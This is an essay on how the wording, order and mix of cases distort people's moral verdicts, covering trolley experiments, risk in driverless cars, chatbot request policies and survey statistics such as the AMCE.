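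The missile studies are part of a wider argument that researchers can learn little about a person's principles from their response to a single ratio of lives lost to lives saved. In another of the 2023 studies, 110 people judged plans to save a group from terrorists by killing bystanders. On average, they opposed killing 99 people to save 100 (confidence −2.23), were roughly neutral about killing one to save two (0.11), and supported killing one to save 100 (2.20). This fits threshold deontology, the view that a rule against killing holds until enough lives are at stake. Someone with this view could reject killing one person to save five but accept killing one to save 100, so a single refusal doesn't show that a person holds an absolute rule.

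The story around the numbers can also affect verdicts. Killing one to save two averaged −0.16 when respondents read a bare summary of a plan against terrorists, and 2.00 in the detailed missile story. Ryazanov and colleagues relate the difference to how concrete the cases are. But the plan against the terrorists requires the bystander's death, whereas the deaths in the field are a side effect of stopping the missile. That difference is morally important under the doctrine of double effect, so the comparison can't show that detail alone changed the verdicts.

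### Fried's objection and the defence of stipulation

In *What Does Matter?* (2012), the legal scholar Barbara Fried argues that trolley cases, in which the harm is certain, have diverted moral philosophy from risk, the form that most real harm takes. People seldom choose to kill an identified stranger to save five others, but they do drive to work, build houses and sell medicines, and these activities occasionally kill people whom nobody could have named beforehand. A rule against killing one person to save five is little help in setting a speed limit, because it would forbid all driving if it covered every act that might kill someone, and would barely apply to driving if it covered only acts that are certain to kill.

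Vaccination can be described as either a certain harm or a risk. In his exchange with Kahane, Conway lists a vaccine that will harm a few people but save many more among his examples of moral dilemmas. Harm may be practically certain across a population, while each patient faces only a small risk. An organizer can therefore write an accurate case about either the deaths the campaign will cause or the chance one patient takes.

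Fried's complaint is strongest as a criticism of what philosophers have chosen to study. It doesn't show that they can't answer questions about risk. In 2021, Ryazanov and colleagues pointed to a debate over whether contractualism, which asks what principles people could justify to one another, can explain ordinary views about imposing risks. Several contributions to that debate came out after Fried's article.

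The usual defence of stipulation compares it to experimental control. A chemist who wants to know what a catalyst does keeps the temperature fixed, even though temperatures vary outside the laboratory. Similarly, a philosopher can fix the number of deaths and ask whether it matters if a death is a means or a side effect. On this view, someone who answers that the large man might not stop the trolley has changed a condition that was meant to stay fixed.

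This is a good reply to a philosopher who refuses to consider a hypothetical case. It is less convincing in a survey, because a control works only if it holds the factor constant. The respondents who gave the five an 84% chance in Switch and 69% in Footbridge did not hold it constant, regardless of the instructions in the text.

Even respondents who accept every stipulation may give verdicts that don't apply to other situations. James Wilson (2016) distinguishes internal from external validity in *Internal and External Validity in Thought Experiments*. A thought experiment has internal validity if it isolates the feature it is meant to test, and external validity if the resulting judgment holds in other situations. A medical trial can show that a drug worked for the patients in it without showing that it will work for older patients who take other medicines. Likewise, a sound verdict on a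 case where death is certain may not settle what to do when death is only probable.

Jonathan Dancy (1985) argues in *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* that real situations contain more morally relevant facts than imaginary ones, and that a consideration may count differently when other facts accompany it. In Footbridge, for example, it hardly matters that the push is irreversible if everyone knows it will work. But if the person pushing might be mistaken, irreversibility becomes a strong reason to wait, so adding doubt to the case does more than discount the value of saving five lives.

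Jakob Elster's *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (2011) discusses whether people can judge imaginary cases reliably. People form their moral intuitions in a world where drastic acts often go wrong, and those intuitions may be unreliable when a story guarantees success. Strange cases can still serve as counterexamples, but an organizer who wants to set a policy needs more than counterexamples, because the policy will apply mostly to situations where the outcome is uncertain.

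### Cars that cannot know who will die

Outcomes in driving are often uncertain. The Moral Machine asked people to choose between crashes with known victims, but a car's sensors and software produce estimates. The car may misidentify a shape in the road, a pedestrian may step back, or another driver may brake.

Noah Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) focuses instead on how a driverless car distributes risk throughout a journey, through its speed, distance from other vehicles and lane position. Moving half a metre away from a cyclist may protect the cyclist while bringing the passengers closer to an oncoming lorry. Such a choice rarely kills anyone on a given day, but a fleet will repeat it millions of times. A set of cases in which somebody always dies leaves out these choices.

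In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) asked people about an emergency in which a car could brake in its lane or swerve, and either action might hit someone. Only some versions stated the probabilities of a collision. Participants' preferences varied considerably with the stated probabilities but less when the probabilities were unknown. People tended to regard staying in the lane and braking as a reasonable default, even when it didn't minimize the expected loss.

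An organizer couldn't have learned this using only cases with certain outcomes. A respondent may want a car to hit one person instead of two when the outcomes are certain, but not want it to swerve on a rough estimate. When participants learned that the car had hit someone, their judgments of staying in the lane, the default, also changed less than their judgments of swerving. This matters to whoever has to defend the car's behaviour after a crash, though it doesn't show that the default is the safest policy.

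### Chatbots that cannot know what a user intends

The missing fact in the game company's case was the players' ages, and for a chatbot it is often the user's purpose. Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car without a key. An organizer could write one case where the user has locked the keys inside and another where the user plans to steal the car. Most judges would probably help the owner and refuse the thief, but the chatbot receives the same question from both.

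The chatbot needs a policy for everyone who sends that sentence. If a fraction s of the senders are thieves, each honest user gains a benefit B from an answer, and each thief does harm H with it, the expected value of answering is (1 − s)B − sH. If one sender in a hundred is a thief, answering does more good than harm unless H is more than 99 times B. The two verdicts don't provide s, B or H. They show which users the judges want to help, but not how many owners the judges would leave stranded to stop one thief.

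The doubts that Footbridge removes also arise here. The instructions may not work on a modern car, the thief may already know another method, and the owner may be able to call a locksmith. The judges may also disagree about how responsible the chatbot's developer is when a user lies. Asking about the user's purpose is of limited help because a thief can claim to be the owner.

An organizer can instead show judges only what the chatbot would see. The judges will then disagree more, partly because they will guess at s, much as respondents to Footbridge guess at p. Asking for those guesses too lets the organizer distinguish a judge who thinks car thieves are common from one who thinks they are rare but would refuse everyone to stop them.

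## How much does the order of cases change the verdicts?

An order effect occurs when the cases respondents have already seen change their verdict on the next one, which can happen even if they accept every fact in it. The best-documented example involves Switch and Push, the footbridge case. People who have just judged Push are less willing to turn the trolley in Switch, but judging Switch first does little to make people accept the push.

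In a 2008 experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 94% of participants found it acceptable to turn the trolley when Switch came first, compared with 78% when it followed Push. Order made almost no difference to Push, which 46% accepted in one order and 48% in the other. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011) gathered several results of this kind in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* and argued that an action people normally accept loses support when it comes straight after one they reject, while the rejected action gains no support from following an accepted one.

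In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave people the same dilemmas in opposite orders. On a scale from −5 to 5, agreement with turning the trolley averaged 2.9 when that case came first and 1.5 when it followed two medical cases, one of them an organ case much like Transplant. Ratings of the medical cases hardly changed. In another set, order changed the ratings of Switch and of a case about pressing a button, but not of Push. However, Wiegmann and colleagues found this pattern by reanalysing the data, and the original test on the first set was not significant. Petrinovich and O'Neill concluded that the effects of wording and order "were not always large nor did they always appear."

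Wiegmann and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 50 participants at the University of Göttingen. In every case, a runaway train is heading for three railway workers, and an employee called Karl can save them only by doing something that will kill one person. Participants judged five versions, one at a time, and could not change earlier answers. Half started with Push and finished with Switch, and the other half saw the reverse order. The three cases in between introduced the differences gradually, so that each case resembled its neighbours. In Trap, for example, Karl opens a trapdoor under the victim instead of pushing. Another 100 students judged a single case each as a baseline.

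| Case | Disagreed with acting, case judged alone | Disagreed, sequence starting with Switch | Disagreed, sequence starting with Push |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Push | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Trap | 40% | 52% | 80% |
| Redirect | 30% | 40% | 72% |
| Run Over | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Switch | 15% | 32% | 68% |

An organizer who used only one of these sequences would have reported a clear majority for or against turning the train, depending on the sequence. Most participants who began by disapproving kept disapproving. Of the 25 who started with Push, 20 disapproved of pushing, and only three of those 20 approved of turning the train when they reached Switch. Of the 17 who started by approving of Switch, 11 disapproved of pushing when they reached Push.

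The samples were small, so the exact percentages are not reliable. Neither the students who judged only Switch nor the participants who judged it first had read another case beforehand, yet 15% of one group disagreed with acting, compared with 32% of the other.

### Why a "no" carries over more than a "yes"

A wish to be consistent could explain why people repeat a verdict in a similar case. But that wish alone should affect verdicts in both directions, so people who had approved of turning the train would also feel some pressure to approve of the push.

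Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel more need to justify a prohibition than a permission. A parent who forbids a child to play with knives usually has a reason ready, but doesn't need one for letting the child breathe. Someone who starts by rejecting Push may adopt a rule such as "you must not kill an innocent person", which also prohibits the action in every later case. Someone who starts by approving of Switch may not think of any rule to apply to later cases.

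Lanteri and colleagues preferred an explanation based on emotion. On their account, Push arouses a strong reaction that affects later reasoning, but reasoning more calmly about Switch first can't suppress the reaction to Push.

Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, proposed a third explanation, based on the cases' causal structure. In Push, the action kills the man, and his death saves the five. This draws attention to the path from the action to a death. Turning the trolley in Switch also kills someone, the workman, so after Push people can keep attending to that path and judge the action as a killing. When Switch comes first, they may attend to the path from the action to the rescue. In Push, the only path to the rescue runs through the man's death, so a favourable view of the action is harder to carry over. The theory also requires that people would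 normally judge the two cases quite differently, since otherwise there would be no change to see.

Wiegmann and Waldmann tested the theory's predictions in five experiments and used a sixth to examine how people represent the action. The three explanations are compatible, however, and an organizer can expect the order to skew verdicts when a shocking case precedes a similar but milder one, without choosing between them.

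### Do experts resist order effects?

Philosophers argue from cases for a living, so we might expect them to judge each case on its merits. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared them with academics from other fields and with non-academics. Cushman and Greene (2011) report that about 280 philosophers took part, all with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy.

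Participants judged three kinds of paired cases. The first were trolley-style dilemmas. The second compared doing harm with failing to help, such as snatching a life vest from a drowning person versus not offering one's own. The third concerned moral luck, as when two people drive drunk and only one kills somebody.

Philosophers, other academics and non-academics showed order effects of similar size. Demaree-Cotton (2014) tabulated the shifts in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* In the life vest case, 38% of philosophers judged snatching the vest and failing to help morally equivalent when the snatching came first, and 25% did when the failure to help came first. The shift was 13 percentage points among philosophers, 19 among other academics and 11 among non-academics.

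Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for conditions that would reduce the effect. For *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged Switch and either Push or Drop. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

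Switch's average rating rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second, moving from the good side of the neutral point to the bad side. Push's average fell from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 after Switch, and Drop's fell from 4.8 to 4.3. So a favourable verdict does carry over slightly, and the earlier experiments may have been too small to detect it.

Half the participants read instructions to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, twice as long as the others, but the order effect was no smaller. Nor was it smaller among philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise in it or said they'd had a stable opinion about it beforehand. Among ethics specialists, 26% gave the two cases the same rating when Switch came first and 56%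 did when it came second. For other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The difference between specialists and other philosophers could be due to chance, since the comparison included only 99 specialists. The comparison of philosophers with non-philosophers is more reliable, because the study was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference.

Warning respondents about order effects might not help either. When a reader of his blog suggested this, Schwitzgebel replied that a warning could well reduce the effect, but could also increase it by making people more anxious to be consistent.

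Some other irrelevant factors may affect philosophers less. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five such factors on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one case, Carl can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman by making loud noises. Some participants read that the five would be saved as a result, and others that the fisherman would be killed. The wording significantly affected laypeople's answers but not the philosophers'.

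Both groups were affected, however, when the choice was between a sure result and a gamble. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found a large effect of this kind in 2015, using disasters such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options stated how many people would die, but only 32% did when equivalent options stated how many would be saved.

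The evidence that philosophers resist the effect of the saving-or-killing wording is weak. Across Horvath and Wiegmann's five tests, the effects on philosophers were not significantly smaller than those on laypeople. In reply to a question from Schwitzgebel, Wiegmann acknowledged that the shark result for laypeople would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, defends the use of thought experiments in ethics against these findings. He argues that expertise with them depends on considering the scenarios in the right way, which a questionnaire may not let philosophers do. This may justify using thought experiments in philosophy seminars, but most organizers of public elicitation use questionnaires.

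### From verdicts to principles

Organizers often collect verdicts to derive general principles from them, and the 2012 study suggested that order can affect the principles too. After all the cases, participants compared killing one person as a means of saving several others with killing one person as a side effect of saving them. Those who said that killing as a means was worse were counted as endorsing the doctrine of double effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first.

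The gap widened when the order of the moral luck cases pushed in the same direction. Among philosophers, 70% endorsed the doctrine when both pairs were arranged to encourage people to distinguish between the cases, and 28% did when both were arranged to discourage it. Among ethicists with doctorates, the figures were 62% and 29%. Philosophers know this doctrine well, and by this stage all the participants had read the same cases. Schwitzgebel concluded that order had influenced many philosophers' verdicts and that they had then chosen a principle to fit. If he is right, an organizer can't safely check respondents' verdicts against the principles they endorse.

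But Schwitzgebel and Cushman failed to replicate this result in 2015, when 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if Switch came first and 62% if it came second. Unlike the original study, this one put disaster cases between the trolley cases and the question about principles, dropped the moral luck cases, and instructed half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers who didn't know the earlier research took part under conditions close to the original, too few for a proper comparison. The order of cases may affect which principles people endorse, and that possibility is worth guarding against, but the effect hasn't been established.

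The 2015 study did find that the principles people endorse can depend on which cases they have read. Among non-philosophers, 60% of those who had judged Push endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 50% of those who had judged Drop. The doctrine treats Push and Drop alike, since both use the victim's death as a means. But Push also involves shoving someone by hand, and people who recoiled from that may have endorsed the doctrine to explain their reaction.

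An organizer can also infer a principle from the verdicts without asking respondents to endorse it, and the effect of order on this kind of inference is well supported. In a 2015 study, 24% of participants rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, compared with 45% when Switch came second. An organizer who presented Switch first would therefore get much more evidence that the public distinguishes between killing as a means and killing as a side effect.

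The order of cases may also have influenced philosophers' own verdicts. In Thomson's Loop case, the side track curves back towards the five, so a diverted trolley would still hit them unless the one man's body stopped it. Many philosophers have thought it permissible to turn the trolley, and have treated this as a problem for the doctrine of double effect because the man's death is a means to saving the five. In 2008, Michael Otsuka wondered whether they accept turning it only because they first met Loop alongside Switch. Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues later found that 34% of participants denied that turning the trolley was permissible in Loop after reading Switch, compared with 56% after reading Footbridge. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did a preliminary check of published papers and saw no strong link between the order of the cases and the author's conclusions.

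### How many verdicts survive reordering?

Demaree-Cotton thinks philosophers have drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from these experiments. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong had argued that moral intuitions are unreliable because wording and order affect them, and she replies that the size of the effect matters. If 94% of people accept turning the trolley in one order and 78% in the other, then about 84 people in 100 would have given the same answer in either order. Averaged over the significant effects in her survey, which included effects of wording as well as order, about 80% of verdicts would have stayed the same.

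She also expects most everyday moral views to be more robust. Experimenters usually study strange dilemmas on which people have no settled opinion, and research outside ethics suggests that wording matters less when people hold strong attitudes. Reading a different story first, for example, is very unlikely to persuade someone that torturing a child is acceptable.

Her 80% is an upper limit, though, because people can change in opposite directions. If reversing the order led 20 people in 100 to change from yes to no and 15 to change from no to yes, the totals would differ by only five points, although 35 people would have changed their answers. Experiments that give each order to a different group can't detect these opposite changes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) therefore tested the same people under different framings in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and concluded that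 the evidence against the reliability of some moral judgements had become stronger. Andow adds in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing can change how strongly people hold an intuition even when they don't reverse it.

Publication bias may have inflated the reported order effects, since striking results are easier to publish. A meta-analysis led by McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments on how positive or negative wording affects moral judgement. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, which fell to 0.22 after correction for publication bias. Those experiments tested wording, so the same correction can't simply be applied to order effects.

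Even if Demaree-Cotton is right, an organizer needs more stable verdicts than a philosopher who is defending the justification of moral beliefs. A belief that would survive reordering four times in five may be reasonable to hold, but a shift of 16 or 20 points can easily reverse a vote when opinion is divided, as it tends to be on the cases organizers most want to settle.

### Verdicts that change anyway

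People also change their verdicts when the order stays the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), 288 people judged six sacrificial dilemmas and judged them again six to eight days later. Each participant saw the cases in the same order both times. The researchers changed the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognize. In Footbridge, 10% of participants moved from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other, and in a case called Gas, 20% did.

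Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied the same problem in cases meant for training AI systems. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed on up to eight features, such as how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which came up twice in every session. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

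On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were more consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient than when the features were more evenly divided. Someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from their more frequent answer about 34% of the time over six presentations and 38% over ten. Of the 1,410 people who originally took part, those who dropped out or failed attention checks were probably less careful, so the rate for the public may be higher than 20% on hard comparisons.

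Keswani and colleagues also shuffled the comparisons each time, so order effects may have caused some of the changes. Other changes may have been improvements. Some participants relied more and more on the feature they considered most important, which could mean that they were tired or that they had worked out what they thought, and the choices alone don't show which. The instability is also a practical problem for AI systems. When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's choices, the models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group.

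Random changes of mind can pull a survey's result towards an even split without reversing the majority. If 80% of people approve of an action, and everyone has a 10% chance of giving the opposite answer on a given day, the survey will show 74% approval (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). But a fixed order of cases can move many people in the same direction and create a different majority, and recruiting more respondents won't correct this.

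The distinction also matters when researchers show the same people two orders a week apart. If 20% reverse their verdict, the new order may have had no effect, since as many people reversed on Gas when the order stayed the same. Researchers need a comparison group that sees the original order both times.

### What randomizing the order does

The usual precaution is to give each respondent the cases in a random order. This keeps any one sequence from dominating, and it lets the organizer measure the order effect by comparing people who saw a case early with people who saw it late.

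Randomizing the order doesn't remove its effect from the average. Suppose that 80% of people approve of turning the trolley when Switch comes first, and 60% when it follows Push. If half the respondents get each order, overall approval will be 70%, which matches neither group. There is also no reason to think that 70% is closer to what people really believe. Wiegmann and colleagues use the verdict on a case judged alone as their baseline, which is sensible for measuring an effect. But someone who has just thought about Push may have noticed an important fact about Switch, that turning the trolley also kills a man. If so, 60% is the better-informed figure.

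In longer sets, few respondents judge a given case before reading others. With ten cases in random order, Switch comes first for one respondent in ten and directly after Push for another one in ten. Half of all respondents see it at some point after Push. The average verdict on Switch therefore mostly reflects judgments people made after reading other cases, and it could change if the organizer replaced Push with a milder case.

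Randomizing the order helps even less when the organizer wants to know what a particular person thinks. Two people with the same values may give different verdicts because they saw the cases in different orders, and a model trained on each person's answers would represent this as a difference in values.

It also leaves open whether respondents should judge cases one at a time or side by side. Sager, in *Moral preference reversals*, reports six studies with 719 participants that compared the two formats. The acts were directly killing one person to save many and indirectly killing one person to save a few. Participants rated the direct killing as worse when they judged the acts separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they judged them together.

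## How does the mix of cases change the result?

The case mix, meaning the proportion of each kind of case in a set, can affect the result whatever order the cases appear in. A respondent may judge a borderline request more harshly when most of the other requests are harmless. The mix can also change an overall figure, such as how often the public agrees with a chatbot's policy, even if it doesn't change anyone's verdict on any case.

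### How the other cases set the standard

In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory to explain why people's ratings of a thing depend on what else they are rating. According to the theory, someone judging how bad an act is makes two comparisons with the rest of the set. One places the act between the mildest and the worst acts shown, and the other ranks it among them. The judgement J is a weighted average of the two:

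J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the act's distance from the mildest act, divided by the distance between the mildest and the worst. F is the number of milder acts in the set, divided by the number of other acts. Both run from 0 to 1, and w is the weight people give to R. With w at 0.5, an act of severity 5 gets these scores in four invented sets:

| Severities in the set | R | F | J |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
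| 1, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 21 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

The act scores 0.35 when most of the other cases are worse and 0.65 when most are milder, although severity runs from 1 to 9 in both sets. Replacing the case rated 9 with one rated 6 makes the act look worse, because the act is now close to the worst in the set. Replacing the 9 with an atrocity rated 21 makes the act look milder.

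In *The Relativism of Absolute Judgments* (1968), Parducci applied the theory to misdeeds. Students rated how wrong various acts were. Some were given a list of mostly mild acts and others a much nastier list, but several acts were on both. Students rated the shared acts as worse when they appeared in the mild list.

In *Morality Judgments*, Birnbaum (1972) had 81 students rate 16 of Parducci's misdeeds on a nine-point scale, where 9 meant "extremely evil". Keeping a dime found in a telephone booth averaged 1.21, pocketing a tip left for the waitress 5.15, and poisoning a neighbour's barking dog 8.05. Nothing on Birnbaum's list was worse than the poisoning. Range-frequency theory predicts that if he had added a murder, both the poisoning and the theft of the tip would have scored lower.

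A different list of cases may change how people use the scale without changing what they think. Someone rating petty misdeeds on a nine-point scale may put the worst of them near the top without thinking it evil. This is a good reason not to treat the ratings as fixed moral opinions. But if an organizer decides that a chatbot should refuse anything the public rates above 7, each list will produce a different policy, whatever caused the ratings to change.

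Judgements of punishment show a similar pattern. In *Sentencing, severity, and social norms*, Aldrovandi, Wood and Brown (2013) found that people judged the same prison sentence about four times stricter when it was the second longest under consideration than when it was the fifth longest. They also found that people judged the seriousness of their own illegal software downloading by how they believed they ranked against others, rather than by how much they downloaded. The average participant believed that 84% of people downloaded more than they did. So respondents also make comparisons that the organizer didn't supply and can't see, and some of these comparisons are badly mistaken.

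Professional judges also make relative judgements when sentencing real defendants. *Relative judgments* (2016) used sentencing data from courts that assign cases at random, so some judges get milder caseloads than others by chance. Judges with milder caseloads ordered longer sentences and were more likely to exceed the range recommended by the sentencing guidelines. The way people use rating scales is unlikely to explain this result, since the judges were setting prison terms.

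Combining acts in a single case has a different effect from presenting them separately. In his main experiments, Birnbaum asked students how wrong it would be to do both of two things, such as pocketing the tip and poisoning the dog. Their judgement of the pair was closer to that of the worse act, especially when the two differed greatly in severity. If they had been averaging the two acts, the milder one would have softened the judgement by the same amount whatever it was paired with. When an organizer puts a minor deception and a serious theft in one case, the answers will mostly reflect what people think of the theft, whereas using separate cases may make the deception look trivial.

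### When the worst cases become rare

The mix can also change during a long session. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when one kind of case becomes rare. In one of their seven studies, 84 Harvard students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments on people.

Levari and colleagues wrote 381 proposals for experiments and asked online raters whether each experiment should be allowed. They used the average ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical groups, then kept those the raters agreed on most. In one ethical proposal, participants would list cities they would like to visit. In an ambiguous one, researchers would give people a plant that caused itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. In an unethical one, people would be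 asked to lick a piece of frozen human faeces. On average, raters leaned towards allowing the ambiguous proposals.

For half the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the others, a third of the first 96 proposals were unethical, and the proportion then fell in steps to about 4% for the last 72. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals than they had been at the start, but students whose mix stayed the same did not.

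The sceptic's objection about rating scales is weaker when the choice is between approving and rejecting, because a student who rejects the plant experiment has blocked it rather than just placed it higher on a scale. But the students knew they were playing a role, and they may have assumed that an ethics board is supposed to reject a certain share of proposals.

Levari and colleagues call the shift prevalence-induced concept change. They studied it most thoroughly by asking students to classify coloured dots as blue or not blue. When blue dots became rare, students began to call some purple dots blue. Warning them that blue dots would become rarer didn't prevent this, nor did telling them to be consistent or paying them for consistency. When blue dots became more common, the opposite happened. The team did not test the warnings and payments with the ethics proposals, so we can only guess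 whether moral judgements would be as hard to correct.

An organizer collecting verdicts on requests to a chatbot might save effort by dropping the ones that everybody would refuse, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, since the answers are predictable. A question about opening a locked car without a key may then be among the worst in the set, and respondents may refuse it more often. If a security team fills the set with attempted attacks, respondents could refuse the same question less often.

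Judging by comparison is sometimes appropriate. Levari and colleagues remark that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. Organizers can reasonably ask for relative judgements if they want to know which requests deserve a human reviewer's limited time, but they usually need a fixed standard if they want to know whether a chatbot may answer a particular request.

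### How general is the shift?

Later work supports the effect but also shows its limits. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) copied the design of the ethics study. It had 138 students decide whether each of 240 statements, such as one about a person who has few social contacts and tends to withdraw, described part of a mental illness. When clear symptoms became rare, students were more likely to count other statements as signs of illness. The effect was small (p = 0.02), and the team calculated that the study had only about a 65% chance of detecting it, so a repeat of the same size could easily miss it.

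Rarity can also have the opposite effect. People searching for something rare, such as a tumour on a scan, usually become less willing to report it. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how experts and novices identify cancerous cells, the direction of the effect can depend on whether people learn after each answer if they were right. Lyu and colleagues had earlier found that people became more willing to report the rare thing without this feedback, as in the ethics study, and less willing with it. Moral elicitation rarely includes such feedback because the organizer has no answer key, so its conditions resemble those in which the concept expands.

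Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, question whether the effect is a general feature of how people sort things into categories. They cite research in which it appeared in judgements of women's body size but not men's. If social expectations determine where it appears, an organizer can't assume it affects privacy cases and violence cases equally.

Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network to sort numbers into two categories, one of which became rare partway through. The network made the opposite error from the human participants. On a test with few examples of the rare category, it recognized all the common examples but only 61% of the rare ones. The data were artificial and the network was tiny, so the result doesn't show how modern AI systems would behave. It does suggest that an organizer who trains a model on people's verdicts shouldn't expect the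 model to reproduce, or cancel out, the effect of the mix on those people.

Range-frequency theory is one explanation of the shift. When severe acts become rare, an ambiguous act ranks as more severe among the acts shown, even if the worst act stays the same. In the invented sets above, replacing most of the acts worse than 5 with milder ones raised the ambiguous act's score from 0.35 to 0.65. Levari tested this explanation in 2022 and, as Albrecht and Spektor report, found that making the remaining members of the rare category more extreme reduced or removed the effect, much as the atrocity of severity 21 brought the score back down to 0.50. An organizer could in principle add a few terrible cases to counter the shift, but would first have to decide how lenient respondents ought to be.

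It is still unclear how long the shift lasts. A respondent may form a lasting new standard from the whole set, or may react only to the last few cases and answers.

The results also seem to conflict with the trolley experiments, in which people judged turning the trolley more harshly after judging the push. If a severe case always made a milder one look better, Switch should have gained support after Push. Perhaps the results differ because Switch and Push are so alike that a rule adopted for one obviously applies to the other, whereas a verdict on making people lick faeces gives respondents no rule about itchy plants. The number of cases may also matter, since two cases give respondents little sense of a range. Until researchers test these possibilities directly, an organizer who adds severe cases to a set can't be sure which way the other verdicts will move.

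### Totals that change when no verdict does

Even if respondents judge each case without being influenced by the others, the mix still affects any total that combines different kinds of case.

Suppose people agree with a chatbot's policy 90% of the time in cases about honesty and 60% of the time in cases about politics. An organizer who uses two honesty cases for every political one will report 80% agreement, because (2 × 90 + 60) / 3 = 80. With two political cases for every honesty case, the figure is 70%. The organizer could report anything from 60% to 90% by changing the proportions, even if no respondent changed their mind. OpenAI has published an overall agreement figure of this kind for its rules.

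By surveying ten times as many people, the organizer could estimate the 80% agreement on the first mix more precisely, but would learn nothing about whether that mix was appropriate.

Comparisons between totals can be even more misleading. Suppose the company revises its policy, and agreement rises to 92% on honesty and 62% on politics. If the first survey used two honesty cases for every political one and the second did the reverse, total agreement falls from 80% to 72%. Someone who saw only the totals would think the public liked the new policy less, even though it liked the policy better on both subjects.

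Dropping dilemmas on which nearly everyone agrees, such as Transplant, lowers the average agreement across a set even though nobody has changed their verdict.

### Effects that depend on the mix

Organizers often want to know which features of a case influence people's choices. Many use a conjoint experiment, in which respondents repeatedly choose between two options whose features vary at random. Political scientists have used the method to study how voters choose between candidates who differ in age, sex, party and experience.

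The usual summary is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the average change in the chance that an option is chosen when one feature changes, averaged over the other features as they occur in the cases shown. If δ(c) is the effect of the feature in context c, and p(c) is the share of cases with that context, then

AMCE = Σ p(c) × δ(c)

The formula includes p(c), so the result depends on the mix of cases the organizer chooses. Suppose respondents choose between replies from a legal chatbot, and the feature is a recommendation to see a lawyer. When the user faces a criminal charge, the recommendation makes respondents 30 percentage points more likely to choose a reply (+0.30). When the user wants a refund for a broken kettle, it makes them 20 percentage points less likely to choose it (−0.20).

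If the two contexts are equally common, the AMCE is 0.5 × 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 = +0.05, and the organizer may conclude that people like to be sent to a lawyer. If only one user in ten faces a criminal charge, the AMCE is 0.1 × 0.30 − 0.9 × 0.20 = −0.15, and the conclusion reverses. The sign changes when criminal charges make up 40% of the cases. Respondents want a recommendation when the matter is serious and none when it is trivial, but neither figure shows this.

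Short definitions of the AMCE tend to obscure its dependence on the mix of cases. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) describe it as the isolated effect of an attribute, controlling for all the others. This is accurate in the sense that varying the features at random keeps the effect of one from being mistaken for the effect of another. But a reader could easily take it to mean that the effect is the same whatever the other features are.

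The Moral Machine reported its main results as AMCEs, and Ng and Kasneci used its country-level estimates as a benchmark for AI systems. They changed the question from whom a car should spare to whom a robot should help first, and compared the choices of four language models with the preferences of people in the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. The benchmark ranks 117 countries from 0, the weakest preference, to 1, the strongest. On saving more people, the United States scores 0.68 and Japan 0.00, although people in both countries prefer on balance to save the larger group.

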